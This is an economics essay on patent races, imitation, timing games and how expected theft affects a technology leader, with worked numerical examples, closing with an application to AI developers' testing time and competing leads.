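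The best share for the loser depends on how patient the firms are. Racing matches the joint optimum when the loser gets 40% if the discount rate r is 5%, or 25% if r is 50%.

The equation also shows why both firms keep doing research when they split the prize equally. If one stopped while the other continued at a rate of 0.15, it would save its research costs but wait longer for its half of the prize, and the value of the race to it would fall from 0.348 to 0.302. But a firm whose rival was doing all the research, at the rate best for a firm researching alone, would gain only about 0.024 by joining in. If opening a laboratory cost more than that, one firm could end up as the inventor and the other as the imitator.

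### Would a firm be sorry to see its rival succeed?

In the table, racing firms do the jointly best amount of research exactly where the loser's payoff, F, equals the value of staying in the race, V. Doraszelski proved this result in his work on rent dissipation, the loss of part of an invention's profits through wasteful competition for them. If F is less than V, a firm loses when its rival succeeds. Each firm's research then harms the other, and both do too much because neither takes that harm into account. If F is more than V, a firm gains when its rival succeeds, so each firm's research helps the other and both do too little. The proof covers two identical firms whose success rates don't depend on past effort.

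His two numerical examples are the extreme cases. In the winner-take-all case, the prize is 0.23 and the interest rate is 5%. Each firm's success rate is 0.167 a year, about twice the 0.085 that would maximize their combined profit. In the other case, copying is free, so both firms receive 0.23 as soon as either succeeds. The combined reward is twice as large, yet each firm's success rate falls to 0.073, little more than half the 0.129 that would maximize combined profit. The firms lose about 12% of their maximum combined profit in the winner-take-all case and about 5% when copying is free.

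A firm's response to a faster rival also depends on how its profit incentive (its effort against an idle rival) compares with its competitive threat (its effort against a rival about to succeed). In the two-rival example, when the winner takes everything, the profit incentive is 0.36 and the competitive threat is 1, so a firm works harder when its rival does. With an equal split, they are 0.23 and 0, so a firm eases off. When the loser gets 36%, both are 0.27, and a firm doesn't react.

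Evidence of a race therefore doesn't show that there is too much research. Two companies may both be spending heavily on the same drug. Whether they are spending too much depends on how each would fare if the other found it first, which is hard to observe.

Doraszelski also considered an authority that can set the payoffs. For an invention worth 0.23, he calculated several pairs of payoffs that lead two firms to make the effort that is jointly best. In one, the winner gets 0.112, less than half of what the invention is worth, and the loser gets nothing. In another, they get 0.158 and 0.073, which add up to almost exactly what the invention is worth. In a third, they get 0.23 and 0.188, which leaves the firms much better off, but the total is far more than the invention is worth, so somebody else would have to pay the difference. An authority can thus slow a winner-take-all race either by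 giving the loser more or by giving the winner less.

All these comparisons count only the firms' own profit, but customers usually gain too. Doraszelski cites a study of 17 industrial innovations by Mansfield and colleagues, which found a median return of 56% for society and 25% for the innovating firm. He also mentions the counterargument that firms sometimes collect patents mainly to block one another, which may make an invention worth less to society than to its owner.

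In the two-rival example, suppose that an invention is worth 2 to society as a whole, while the firms together still collect 1. The best success rate for society is then 0.40 instead of 0.27, and the firms reach it when the loser gets 24% of their total. If the invention is worth more than about 5.5, even a winner-take-all race is too slow. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only a small share of the gains would put the average invention far above 5.5, though not necessarily the inventions that companies race for.

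Firms in a race can do more research than is best for them jointly, yet no more than is best for society. In that case, leakage that brings research closer to the firms' joint optimum may move it further from the social optimum.

### Does adding rivals speed up the race?

Reinganum found that with perfect patents, each firm does more research as rivals join. If losers can copy, the effect is ambiguous, because more firms then share the market once the invention exists, which is likely to lower both the winner's payoff, L, and each loser's payoff, F. In her example, rivals copy for free, production costs nothing and demand is linear. Each of n firms then earns 4/(n + 1)² of a monopolist's profit, which is 44% with two firms, 25% with three and 16% with four. In this case, each firm does less research as rivals join.

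The next table compares Loury's assumption, Lee and Wilde's, and this example from Reinganum. A lone seller would earn 1, the discount rate is 10%, and a success rate of x costs x²/2, either once at the start or every year until a firm succeeds. Each cell gives each firm's success rate, with the average wait for the invention in brackets.

| Number of firms | Winner takes all, firms pay at the start | Winner takes all, firms pay as they go | Free copying, firms pay as they go |
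|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 (1.0 years) | 0.70 (0.7 years) | 0.14 (3.5 years) |
| 3 | 0.46 (0.7 years) | 0.81 (0.4 years) | 0.08 (4.1 years) |
| 4 | 0.42 (0.6 years) | 0.86 (0.3 years) | 0.05 (4.6 years) |

A new rival brings the invention forward in both winner-take-all columns, but with free copying it delays the invention because the extra laboratory doesn't make up for the cut in the other firms' effort. In the limit of infinitely many firms, each with a tiny share of the market, no firm does any research.

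This is only one way firms might share the market, and Reinganum called it an illustration. Surveying the models available by 2006, Gilbert similarly concluded that competition usually encourages research when the inventor has exclusive rights and usually discourages it when the inventor does not, with important exceptions. One exception arises when a second firm would have to repeat the research itself. If two sellers would compete the price down to cost, the second firm expects never to earn back its spending, so it stays out. The first inventor then has the market to itself without a patent. A weak legal right therefore leads to a low L only if copying is cheap.

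### What these models leave out

In this section's models, firms choose only how much to spend on research, and chance determines when they succeed. In other models, each firm chooses the date of success. This section does not cover how fast a winner uses its lead or how long it tests the invention before release.

These models also leave out the danger of accidents. They assume that research costs money but that reaching the invention sooner is always good. If hurrying made an accident more likely, and the accident harmed the loser and outsiders as well as the winner, the best speed would be lower than the figures above. An equal split, which leads to too little research in the two-rival example, might then produce about the right amount.

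Security is also missing, because the firms take L and F as given, while in practice a winner can spend money to stop its rival from copying. In the two-rival example, both firms do best when the loser gets about 36%, but the firm that has just won would pay up to 0.365 to keep that share for itself. If both firms expect the winner to do this, and it can do so cheaply, the race becomes winner-take-all again and each firm's expected payoff falls from 0.365 to 0.304.

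Finally, these models assume that each race happens only once. According to *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025), most existing models still either give everything to the winner or treat innovation as a single event. Real races often lead to further ones. Thompson and Kuhn, who devised a way to identify patent races in data, found that they are common, especially in information technology, and that winners go on to do more follow-on research than losers. L should therefore include the value of a head start in the next race, and F should include the value of whatever the loser learns in time for it. Both are hard to estimate without modelling the next race as well.

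In Reinganum's 1985 model, which Gilbert describes, each new invention replaces the last one and earns nothing for anyone but its inventor. The current leader does less research than its challengers because a new invention would partly replace profit it already earns. Firms also start each race level, since past effort doesn't raise their chance of success. In Doraszelski's (2003) simulations, where knowledge builds up over time, a firm that has fallen behind may work harder than the leader, which can rely on what it already knows.

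## When do rivals rush to be first, and when do they wait to copy?

Timing models take the cost of an invention at each date as given and let each firm choose when to pay for it. Waiting helps because the technology gets cheaper or its market grows, but a firm that waits forgoes the gains in the meantime. The delays can be long. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but the first major American producer did not adopt it until 1964, according to Hoppe's (2002) survey of these models, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*.

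A firm with no rival would pick the date that balances the two considerations, but a firm with one must also consider what it will get if its rival moves first.

### The threat of being beaten to it

In a 1981 model by Reinganum, two identical firms each commit at the outset to a date for adopting a technology that lowers their production costs. The price of adopting it falls over time, but the first adopter takes business from the other and gains more from adopting than the second. In equilibrium, one firm adopts early and the other late, and the early adopter earns more.

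Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let each firm watch the other and change its plans instead of committing to an adoption date in advance. If firm 1 intends to adopt at the date that is best for a first mover, firm 2 does better by adopting slightly earlier. Firm 1 would then do better by adopting earlier still. The undercutting stops only at the earliest date when moving first is worth as much as moving second. With two firms, the threat of preemption therefore eliminates the advantage of being first.

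Fudenberg and Tirole found two limits to this result. With more than two firms, payoffs need not become equal. And if a firm would gain little by going first, both firms may wait and adopt together at a late date that suits them better. Hoppe adds a third limit from work by Hendricks. When firms are unsure how capable their rivals are, the first adoption comes later and the first mover keeps part of its advantage.

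### Where rushing turns into waiting

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the first adoption hurts the other firm. A simpler invented example shows what happens when the second firm gains instead. The first mover receives A and pays a cost that starts at K and falls at rate g. At the same moment its rival receives B, by copying. With a discount rate of r, a first move at date t is worth

L(t) = e^(−rt)(A − K·e^(−gt)) to the first mover and F(t) = e^(−rt)B to its rival.

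Take r = g = 0.1, A = 1 and K = 2, with time in years. A firm with no rivals compares the interest it loses by delaying its net gain with the saving from a lower cost. These are equal once the cost has fallen to rA/(r + g) = 0.5, after (1/g)·ln[(r + g)K/(rA)] = 13.9 years. Its net gain is then A·g/(r + g), also 0.5.

If B is below 0.5, each firm would rather be first at year 13.9 than second, so the firms undercut each other with earlier dates until A minus the cost equals B, at date (1/g)·ln[K/(A − B)]. If B is above 0.5, each firm would rather be second, and none wants to move at year 13.9.

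| Rival's gain from copying, B | What the firms do | First move (years) | Cost of moving at that date | Value of the contest to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Rush | 4.7 | 1.25 | −0.156 |
| 0 | Rush | 6.9 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Rush | 9.8 | 0.75 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | Neither | 13.9 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | Wait | 17.2 (median) | 0.36 | 0.125 |
| 1 | Wait | 19.2 (median) | 0.29 | 0.125 |

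In the second row the loser gets nothing, and the winner pays 1 for something worth 1. In the first row the loser ends up worse off than before the race, perhaps because it loses old customers. The winner pays more than the technology is worth to it because it would lose just as much by coming second.

The dates in the last two rows are medians because each firm's choice has to be unpredictable. If a firm knew when its rival would move, it would wait for that date. Suppose B is 1 and neither firm has moved by year 20. Moving then costs 0.27. Waiting costs a firm about 0.046 a year in delayed gains, net of the falling price, but saves it the 0.27 if its rival moves first. Each firm is willing to keep waiting only if its rival moves at a rate of about 17% a year, which is the rate at which both move in the symmetric equilibrium.

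There is also an equilibrium in which one firm moves at year 13.9 and the other copies, because both expect this. In this equilibrium, a larger B does not change the date of the first move. Easier copying would delay it only if it also reduced A, what the first mover earns. If A is 0.8 instead of 1, the first move comes at year 16.1.

### When one firm is already ahead in the market

Katz and Shapiro extended the analysis to rivals with different market positions and let the second firm license or imitate the invention. Their stand-alone and preemption motives correspond to L − 20 and L − F in the earlier drug example, but each firm now has its own values for both. The stand-alone motive determines when a firm would move if no rival could move first.

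They found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. A hypothetical market shows how this can happen. Two firms sell the same product, whose price is 20 minus the total quantity sold. The dominant firm's unit cost is 8 and the small firm's is 11, so they earn 25 and 4 a year, respectively. A minor invention lowers its user's unit cost by 1. A major one lowers any user's unit cost to 2. The table shows yearly gains before subtracting the cost of inventing, and "copied" means that the rival copies the invention immediately and for free.

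| Invention | Stand-alone motive, dominant firm | Stand-alone motive, small firm | Preemption motive, dominant firm | Preemption motive, small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, not copied | 7.1 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| Minor, copied | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Major, not copied | 56 | 60 | 77 | 64 |
| Major, copied | 11 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

The dominant firm gains more from the minor invention whether or not the small firm can copy it, because it sells more units and so saves more in total.

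If the small firm can't copy the major invention, the dominant firm earns 81 if it invents first and 4 if its rival does, while the small firm earns 64 if it wins and nothing if it loses. Winning is therefore worth more to the dominant firm, which is willing to invent earlier than its rival, when the invention is still expensive, even though the small firm's stand-alone motive is slightly larger. If the invention can be copied, both firms earn 36 a year whichever invents it. That is nine times the small firm's present profit, but the dominant firm gains much less because the new process removes its existing cost advantage. Neither firm has a reason to preempt the other, and the small firm is more likely to pay for the research because it loses more by waiting.

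Easy copying can change which firm invents as well as when. The example has special features, such as a market that only two firms can serve, and Katz and Shapiro's result is only a tendency.

### Models in which the cost of copying decides

In the first example, the rival gained B as soon as the first firm moved. In later models, the rival chooses when to enter and pays to do so. *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) considers two identical firms that can enter a new market that tends to grow. The first to enter pays the cost of innovating, and the second pays the cost of imitating, which can be anything from zero to infinity. Imitating costs more when the product is patented or hard to reverse-engineer.

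Firms wait for each other to innovate if copying costs less than a critical amount, and race if it costs more. The following example uses invented figures and assumes steady growth for simplicity. The market starts at size 1 and grows at 10% a year, and the discount rate is 20%. A firm selling alone earns 3 a year times the size of the market, and two sellers each earn 1 a year times the size. Innovating costs 45. The imitator does best to copy when its yearly profit would reach 20% of the cost of copying, or immediately if the first firm launches after that date.

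| Cost of imitating | What the firms do | First launch (years) | Copy arrives (years) | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Wait | 22.0 at the earliest | At once | 0.56 |
| 25 | Neither | 11.0 | 16.1 | 1.00 |
| 30 | Rush | 7.6 | 17.9 | 0.83 |
| 45 | Rush | 5.9 | 22.0 | 0.56 |
| Copying impossible | Rush | 4.1 | Never | 0 |

In the row for 25, the innovator's profits have a present value of 4 while it sells alone and 2 afterwards. Its research costs 5, which leaves 1. The imitator's profits have a present value of 2 and copying costs 1, which also leaves 1. Innovating and imitating are equally profitable, so neither firm has a reason to race to be first or wait to copy.

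A higher imitation cost brings an earlier launch and a longer lead. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, derived this in general, together with the result that the firms' joint value is highest at the critical cost. In a race, undercutting pushes the first firm's payoff down to the second firm's, which falls as copying gets more expensive. In a waiting game, each firm can expect only what the first mover gets, and that rises as copying gets more expensive, because the lead lasts longer. Their joint value therefore falls away on both sides of the critical cost. (In the earlier example it stayed level above the threshold because a larger B took nothing away from A.)

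Customers' interests are different because they benefit from both early launches and early copying. The 2019 model implies that copying should never be so cheap that innovators get no worthwhile lead. It also supports strong protection in steady, slow-growing markets if a firm's private reward for copying exceeds the copy's value to society. If demand grows slowly enough, the best policy can be to rule copying out, so that firms race for the whole market.

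Both cases occur in the drug industry. According to the 2014 paper, a rival can copy an ordinary drug cheaply where no patent stops it, as in India after a 1970 law left medicines without patents. Vaccines are much harder to copy, because manufacturers make them from living micro-organisms and much of the knowledge is in production steps that a rival can't learn from the finished vaccine. A second supplier also has to run its own clinical trials.

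Some evidence suggests that drug launches respond to patent protection in the direction the models predict. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues cite a finding by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman that more extensive patent protection substantially speeds up the introduction of new drugs in a broad sample of countries. Because this protection affects when a company launches a drug in a given country, after most of the research is over, the finding fits a model of timing better than a model of research spending.

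### Uncertain demand and uncertain success

Fast or unpredictable growth in demand makes waiting more likely. A firm that hasn't yet paid can still avoid a bad investment, and this freedom is worth more when demand is less predictable. The follower keeps it for longer than the first mover. In the last example, the critical imitation cost is 25, or 56% of the innovation cost. If the market's growth varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 40%, the critical cost would be nearly 27, or about 60% of the innovation cost. A product that costs 26 to copy would therefore lead to a mild race in the steady market and a waiting game in the volatile one. Faster growth also raises the critical cost, to 62% of the innovation cost if the steady market grows at 16% a year.

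*Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* reaches a similar result by modifying an older model of entry so that the second firm pays less than the first. The modified model predicts that firms prefer to be second when demand is high. The paper draws on a study of oil and gas by Décaire and Wittry (2022), whose evidence supports an advantage for firms that move second and can learn from the first.

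Uncertainty can also delay a race in which nobody can copy. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that can start research toward the same patent, whose value changes unpredictably. Once one starts, the other may have to follow at once. Because each firm knows that starting research would set off a race, both may wait longer than a single firm with no rival would. Firms that delay research are therefore not necessarily waiting to copy one another.

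Firms may also be uncertain whether the technology will work. In a model by Hoppe that her survey describes, the first adopter finds out, and the second learns the result without taking the risk itself. If success is likely enough, the firms race as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. If it is unlikely, each prefers to let the other try first. Near the threshold between these two cases, a slightly lower chance of success can leave both firms better off, because it ends a race that was reducing their profits. In Mariotti's related model, where every firm always prefers that others go first, there is a chance that no firm ever adopts.

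The evidence on whether it is better to go second is mixed. Hoppe reports that Golder and Tellis found that later entrants did better on average across 50 markets, partly because their study included the pioneers that failed, almost half of the total. But Genesove found signs of preemption among American newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses in the 1960s. Where one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy the new press than papers that still had a rival.

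### The assumptions behind the delay

In these models, easier copying usually delays the first move because it weakens the motive to preempt and, past a certain point, gives each firm a reason to let the other go first. Models of spending races give a similar result.

The most important assumption is that the follower gains only after the leader has acted. *Strategic R&D with Knowledge Spillovers and Endogenous Time to Complete* (Lukach, Kort and Plasmans, 2007) states this explicitly. Its firms keep their knowledge secret during research, and part of it reaches the slower firm when the faster one finishes. Weak spillovers then make preemption more likely, and strong ones make waiting more likely. A firm waiting for a spillover needs its rival to finish, but if it could take the rival's unfinished work, it would lose nothing when the rival held back.

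Most of the models also assume that the rivals are similar. Lukach and colleagues found that when one firm is far better at research, neither preemption nor waiting is likely. The better firm almost always leads, and when it finishes depends on the gains from finishing early and the cost of hurrying.

These models assume that firms see each other's moves at once, can't undo their own and know what every outcome is worth, as Smirnov and Wait (2013) set out in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*. A firm that could develop an invention in secret would give its rival less chance to react. The firms' inability to commit also matters, because it turned Reinganum's orderly sequence into a race.

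The result can also depend on how the technology improves. In the main examples, it gets cheaper or its market grows without any effort from the firms. In *Innovation timing games*, Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005) considered firms that pay for research while they wait. The contest to introduce a new product becomes a waiting game when research is expensive, but the contest to improve a production process is a waiting game however much research costs.

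In *Preemption with a second-mover advantage*, Smirnov and Wait (2021) showed that a firm may move first even when, at every date, both firms would be better off following than leading. Suppose, for example, that leading today is worth 10 to a firm and following today is worth 12, but its rival won't move until next year, when following will be worth only 8. The firm would prefer to follow today, but since the rival won't lead, it moves first and gets 10 rather than waiting for 8.

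Finally, in most of these models, the follower's entry is the only decision left after the first move. The leader collects its payoff and does not choose how aggressively to exploit its lead before the follower copies it.

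## Does an expected theft make a leader use its lead faster?

The winner of a real technology race still has to turn its invention into a gain, and if it expects a theft, it may not have long to do so. How long it tests the technology and how fast it then uses its lead determine what the lead is worth, and so how much anyone will spend to win it.

### A lead to use or lose

Suppose a company has just won a race and can now make one large, lasting gain worth 1, such as signing long contracts with all the hospitals in a country. The company chooses its pace, z, the chance per year of completing the deal, and pays z²/2 a year until the deal is complete. Thieves steal the technology at a rate of q per year, which the company cannot change, and pass it to competitors, after which the hospitals have no reason to sign. The discount rate is 10%.

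Let W be the value of being ahead. As with a place in the two-rival race, a year's interest on W must equal what the leader expects from its position:

0.1W = z(1 − W) − qW − z²/2

Completing the deal turns W into 1, and a theft turns it into 0. The leader raises its pace until the cost of a little more, z, equals the gain from success, 1 − W. If R stands for 0.1 + q, the solution is

z = −R + √(R² + 2R), and W = 1 − z

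The risk of theft enters only through R, so it affects the leader exactly as a higher discount rate would. Similarly, in *Faustmann Rotation and population dynamics in the presence of a risk of destructive events* (2013), a study of when to thin and cut a forest that a disaster may destroy, the yearly risk is added to the interest rate. If some of the trees would survive, the risk is first multiplied by the share that would die.

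The last column of the table puts W into the earlier two-rival race as the winner's payoff, L, with nothing for the loser.

| Leak rate q | Leader's pace z | Chance of collecting before a theft | Value of the lead W | Each rival's effort to win the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 82% | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 73% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 61% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
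| 0.9 | 0.73 | 45% | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The row for 0.4 satisfies the equation. The chance of success adds 0.382, the risk of theft subtracts 0.153 and the effort subtracts 0.191. That leaves 0.038, which is 10% of W.

Expected theft makes the leader use its lead faster but weakens the race to get ahead. As the leak rate rises from 0 to 0.9, the leader doubles its pace and quadruples its annual spending, yet it still fails more often than not. Rivals put less than half as much effort into winning the lead because it is worth less.

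Which effect matters more depends on what one is worried about. With no theft, the race takes 1.1 years on average, and the leader would then need another 2.8 years to make its gain. With a leak rate of 0.9, the race takes 2.5 years, and the leader would then need another 1.4 years if no theft occurred. Both totals happen to be about 3.9 years with these figures, so someone who looked only at the final date would see no effect of theft.

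Setting the loser's payoff to zero makes sense if the thief is an outsider, but if the loser is the thief, losing the race is less bad for it. Suppose a stolen copy is worth 0.3 to the loser and the leak rate is 0.4. The loser's payoff is then about 0.11, and each rival's effort falls to 0.23 instead of 0.28.

### When theft gives no reason to hurry

The leader speeds up because a theft leaves it with nothing. At a leak rate of 0.4, its pace is 0.62. The pace would be 0.42 if the leader received half of the prize at the moment of the theft, and 0.52 if it kept a claim to half the prize but still had to work for it. The leader would speed up if a theft left it with less than 0.64, the value of a lead that nobody threatens, and slow down if a theft left it with more.

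The gain from a lead may also be a steady income instead of a single prize. Suppose a lead brings in 0.1 a year until somebody steals the technology. The lead is worth 1 if there is no risk of theft and 0.2 if the leak rate is 0.4. The leader can't avoid any of this loss by hurrying, because it can't collect next year's income this year. It may even do less with its lead. An improvement that adds 0.01 a year to its income is worth 0.1 without the risk and only 0.02 with it, so the leader will turn down many improvements it would otherwise have made.

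Something similar happens when a leader has to spend money before it can use its lead. If the hospital company first had to build a factory for 0.3, it would still build it at a leak rate of 0.4, when the lead is worth 0.38. At a leak rate of 0.9 the lead is worth 0.27, so the company would leave its invention unused.

Some evidence that expected theft speeds up use comes from natural resources, where a government or a private thief may take the owner's property. The usual expectation is that an owner who fears this will extract the resource quickly. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, scored countries on how secure ownership was, using their form of government, their political stability and how much they invested. Countries with less secure ownership lost more forest. A difference of one standard deviation in security went with a difference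 of 2.3% in the five-year change in forest cover, about half of the average change.

Oil showed the opposite pattern, with one standard deviation more security associated with about 46% more drilling and 25% more production from known reserves. Bohn and Deacon's explanation is that anyone with an axe can cut down a tree, whereas an oil company has to pay for exploration and equipment before it can sell any oil. Over shorter periods, they found hints of the use-it-or-lose-it response. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, where ownership was among the least secure and its security changed a lot, production rose when the risk did, but in four other countries it fell. The link between security and drilling comes mostly from comparing countries, which differ in many ways, and it disappeared when they allowed for each country's permanent characteristics.

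Drug companies show the same reluctance with products that already exist. They launch new drugs later where patents are weaker, because they must pay for approval and distribution in each country. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, covers 642 drugs in 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. Moving from no patents on the drugs themselves to long ones cut the wait for a launch by about 55%, while short patents made no difference.

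Whether AI is more like timber or oil depends on how it is used. A developer that can run a finished model on computers it already owns needs little upfront investment, while one that must first build data centres needs a great deal. However, a data centre, unlike an oil well, keeps much of its value after the theft because it can run other models.

A leader that expects a theft may also settle for a poor use of its technology, because it can't count on being ahead when a good one comes along. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models a similar choice, in which the owner of a secret capability can use it now or save it for a more important occasion, at the risk that it stops working in the meantime. In the paper's example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6. If an unused capability has a 10% chance of lasting another year, the owner does best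 to use it at once, even for a stake of 1. If it is certain to last, the owner should wait for a 4 or better. The hospital example doesn't include the possibility of settling for a poor use, because waiting there never brings a better prize.

### When does the clock start?

In the hospital example, the danger begins when the company wins the race. A party that wins a year earlier gets the same lead a year sooner, which adds only about 0.04 to the value of winning when the leak rate is 0.4.

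Some leads end on a fixed date instead, perhaps because a rival's own project is due to finish then. The same equation, with W shrinking as the date approaches, gives a two-year lead a value of 0.46 and a one-year lead a value of 0.32. Winning a year earlier now adds 0.17, after discounting, because it also makes the lead a year longer. A fixed date still lowers the value of winning, but a late winner loses much of that value, so the argument that expected leakage slows a race is weaker here. The leader's pace also rises as the date approaches, from 0.54 with two years left to 0.68 with one, whereas it stays the same under a constant risk of theft.

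Patents have a similar time limit, which runs while the inventor is still testing. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, note that companies in many industries file for a patent on discovery, long before the first sale. They compare two trials of prostate cancer treatments. The trial for advanced cancer took 3 years, while the trial for cancer caught early took 18, because researchers had to wait much longer to see who survived. A twenty-year patent filed at the start of each trial would leave 17 years of protected sales after the short one and 2 after the long one. A private company funded the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute funded the long one.

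The pattern held more widely. Budish and colleagues' data included almost 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread through the body, and just over 6,000 for cancers that had not. The pattern disappeared for cancers where regulators accept quicker measures than survival, which suggests that the length of testing caused it. They couldn't tell how much of the effect came from the patent clock and how much from companies' impatience. One remedy they considered was starting the patent clock when the product goes on sale.

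When an AI developer's lead starts to run down depends on how rivals copy its model. Thieves can copy the weights as soon as training ends, but distillation can't begin until the developer gives outsiders access. Suppose a developer tests a new model for two months before giving outsiders access. If rivals will have stolen the weights 12 months after training ends, testing uses up 17% of the lead. If they will have them after 3 months, it uses up 67%. If distillation is the only danger, testing uses up none of the lead, whether the lead is 12 months or 3. It only postpones the gains, which reduces their value by less than 2% at a 10% annual discount rate.

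These figures assume that the length of the lead is known. If only the average length is known, two months of testing carries a 15% chance of losing the whole lead when the average is 12 months, and a 49% chance when it is 3 months.

A short lead can change how much testing a careful developer would choose. In another invented example, a new model has a 50% chance of causing an accident that wipes out the developer's gain, and every two months of testing halve that chance. The developer does best to stop testing when the chance of an accident has fallen to

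p = R / (R + 0.35)

where R is now the monthly discount rate plus the monthly leak rate during testing, and 0.35 is the monthly rate at which testing reduces the danger.

| Danger during testing | Time spent testing | Chance of an accident on release |
|---|---|---|
| No leak until release | 8.8 months | 2% |
| Theft, after 12 months on average | 2.5 months | 21% |
| Theft, after 3 months on average | Less than a day | 50% |

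Given its own losses, the developer in the last row prefers an even chance of an accident to giving thieves two more months. If its loss from an accident were twice as large, it would test for two months longer in every row. Harm to other people wouldn't make it test longer, because the example counts only the developer's own losses.

A developer can also use a model internally before releasing it. Where distillation is the main danger, a developer that expects leakage may therefore release the model slowly but start using it internally sooner. This helps testing only if the developer tests the model before using it internally.

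### Testing under pressure from rivals

Rivals can also end a lead by developing the technology independently, and they may be working on it while the leader tests. The best evidence on how this affects care comes from science. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied researchers who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which scores each result for quality. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. Projects that looked more promising attracted more competing teams. Hill and Stein found that researchers finished projects near the top in promise more than two months faster than those near the bottom, and that their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

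Promising projects may also have lower quality because they are harder, but the link between promise and low quality was weaker among government-funded groups, who cared less about being first. In Hill and Stein's survey experiment, researchers led to expect more competition planned to work faster and make fewer quality checks. Later teams repaired most of the damage, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Scientists can redo a poor protein structure, but a developer may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous model.

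Miles Brundage argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as the technology improves.

The protein results also suggest that expected theft could relieve some of the pressure it creates, because the most valuable prizes caused the most rushing and theft makes a prize less valuable. In the hospital example, raising the leak rate from 0 to 0.4 lowers each rival's success rate from 0.46 to 0.28. If the first party to release wins, and the rival doesn't know it is behind and keeps working at that rate, the leader's chance per year of losing its lead while it tests rises from 0.46 to 0.68. It would have risen to 0.86 if the rival had worked as hard as before, so the rival's reduced effort cancels a little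 under half of the added pressure.

### Can a short AI lead become a lasting gain?

All of this assumes that there is something to collect before the lead ends. Whether that is true of AI is in dispute.

People who think a short lead in AI could settle the race often speak of a "decisive strategic advantage". Sam Roggeveen explains the term in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He quotes the writer Dan Wang, who traces it to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On this view, an AI system that reaches a certain ability might improve itself within weeks or even hours and give its owner a scientific advantage that nobody could overcome, so a lead of a few months would be enough. Another Lowy Institute article describes the winner's monopoly as almost endless and concludes that rivals will feel forced to launch unfinished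 and unsafe systems. This rush comes from fear of the other side's own success rather than fear of theft, and it would be strongest if nothing ever leaked.

Wang himself is sceptical. He wrote in December 2025 that Chinese developers were behind the American ones, but not by years, and that unless the advantage were immediately decisive, the United States would not keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it did not keep one on the atomic bomb. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a state with a huge economic lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so some of the gains people imagine may be unattainable.

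Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, make the broadest case against a lasting gain. They argue that knowledge about AI leaks too easily for a lead to last. They also argue that commercial leads are weak, because users switch between models according to cost and convenience, and a model doesn't become much more useful as more people adopt it. They grant that there are good arguments on both sides about whether companies will find a way to keep customers. The managers in the Yale survey, who rated lead time and sales efforts above patents, would probably have expected some companies to do so.

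Arbel and Tokson treat self-improvement as the possible exception, but reply that it would give a durable advantage only if growth were exponential. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, they argue, and shortages of hardware and electricity would slow growth. The shape of growth does matter a great deal. Suppose that a rival starts improving its AI in the same way six months after the leader. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If ability instead grows by the same amount every six months, the leader is twice as capable at first but only 10% ahead after five years. A rival that stole the leader's latest model could close either gap, at least until the leader's larger supply of computer chips, if it had one, gave it a new lead.

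A middle position, which Arbel and Tokson partly share, is that a developer could try to turn a temporary lead in models into a longer one in things that are hard to copy. They accept that some technological leads, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, investment and know-how that nobody can download. They think a sustainable American lead in AI depends on chips, data centres and power generation. But power stations and chip factories generally take years to build, so the developer would have to pay for them with the earnings from a lead of a few months, long before they were finished.

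Changing the size of the prize in the hospital example shows why this dispute matters. The table compares no theft with a leak rate of 0.4.

| Lasting gain available to the leader | Leader's pace, no theft | Leader's pace, theft | Effort to win the race, no theft | Effort to win the race, theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.17 (up 38%) | 0.06 | 0.03 (down 59%) |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.62 (up 72%) | 0.46 | 0.28 (down 39%) |
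| 5 | 0.90 | 1.79 (up 98%) | 2.76 | 2.17 (down 21%) |

If Arbel and Tokson are right that the winner has little to gain, expected theft mostly discourages racing and does little to make the leader use its lead faster. If a short lead can bring an enormous gain, expected theft discourages racing much less and makes the leader hurry much more. Parties act on their beliefs about the prize, so a developer or government that wrongly expected a decisive advantage would rush just as much as one that was right.

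## What happens when a rival steals the technology in the middle of a race?

In the hospital example, a theft ended the leader's chance of collecting anything. But most technologies take several steps to develop, and a rival may steal the results of an early step before anyone has a finished product. The thief then moves forward and the race continues. Predicting whether the theft speeds up or slows down the race requires a model in which a firm can be ahead or behind.

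### Effort when ahead, behind and level

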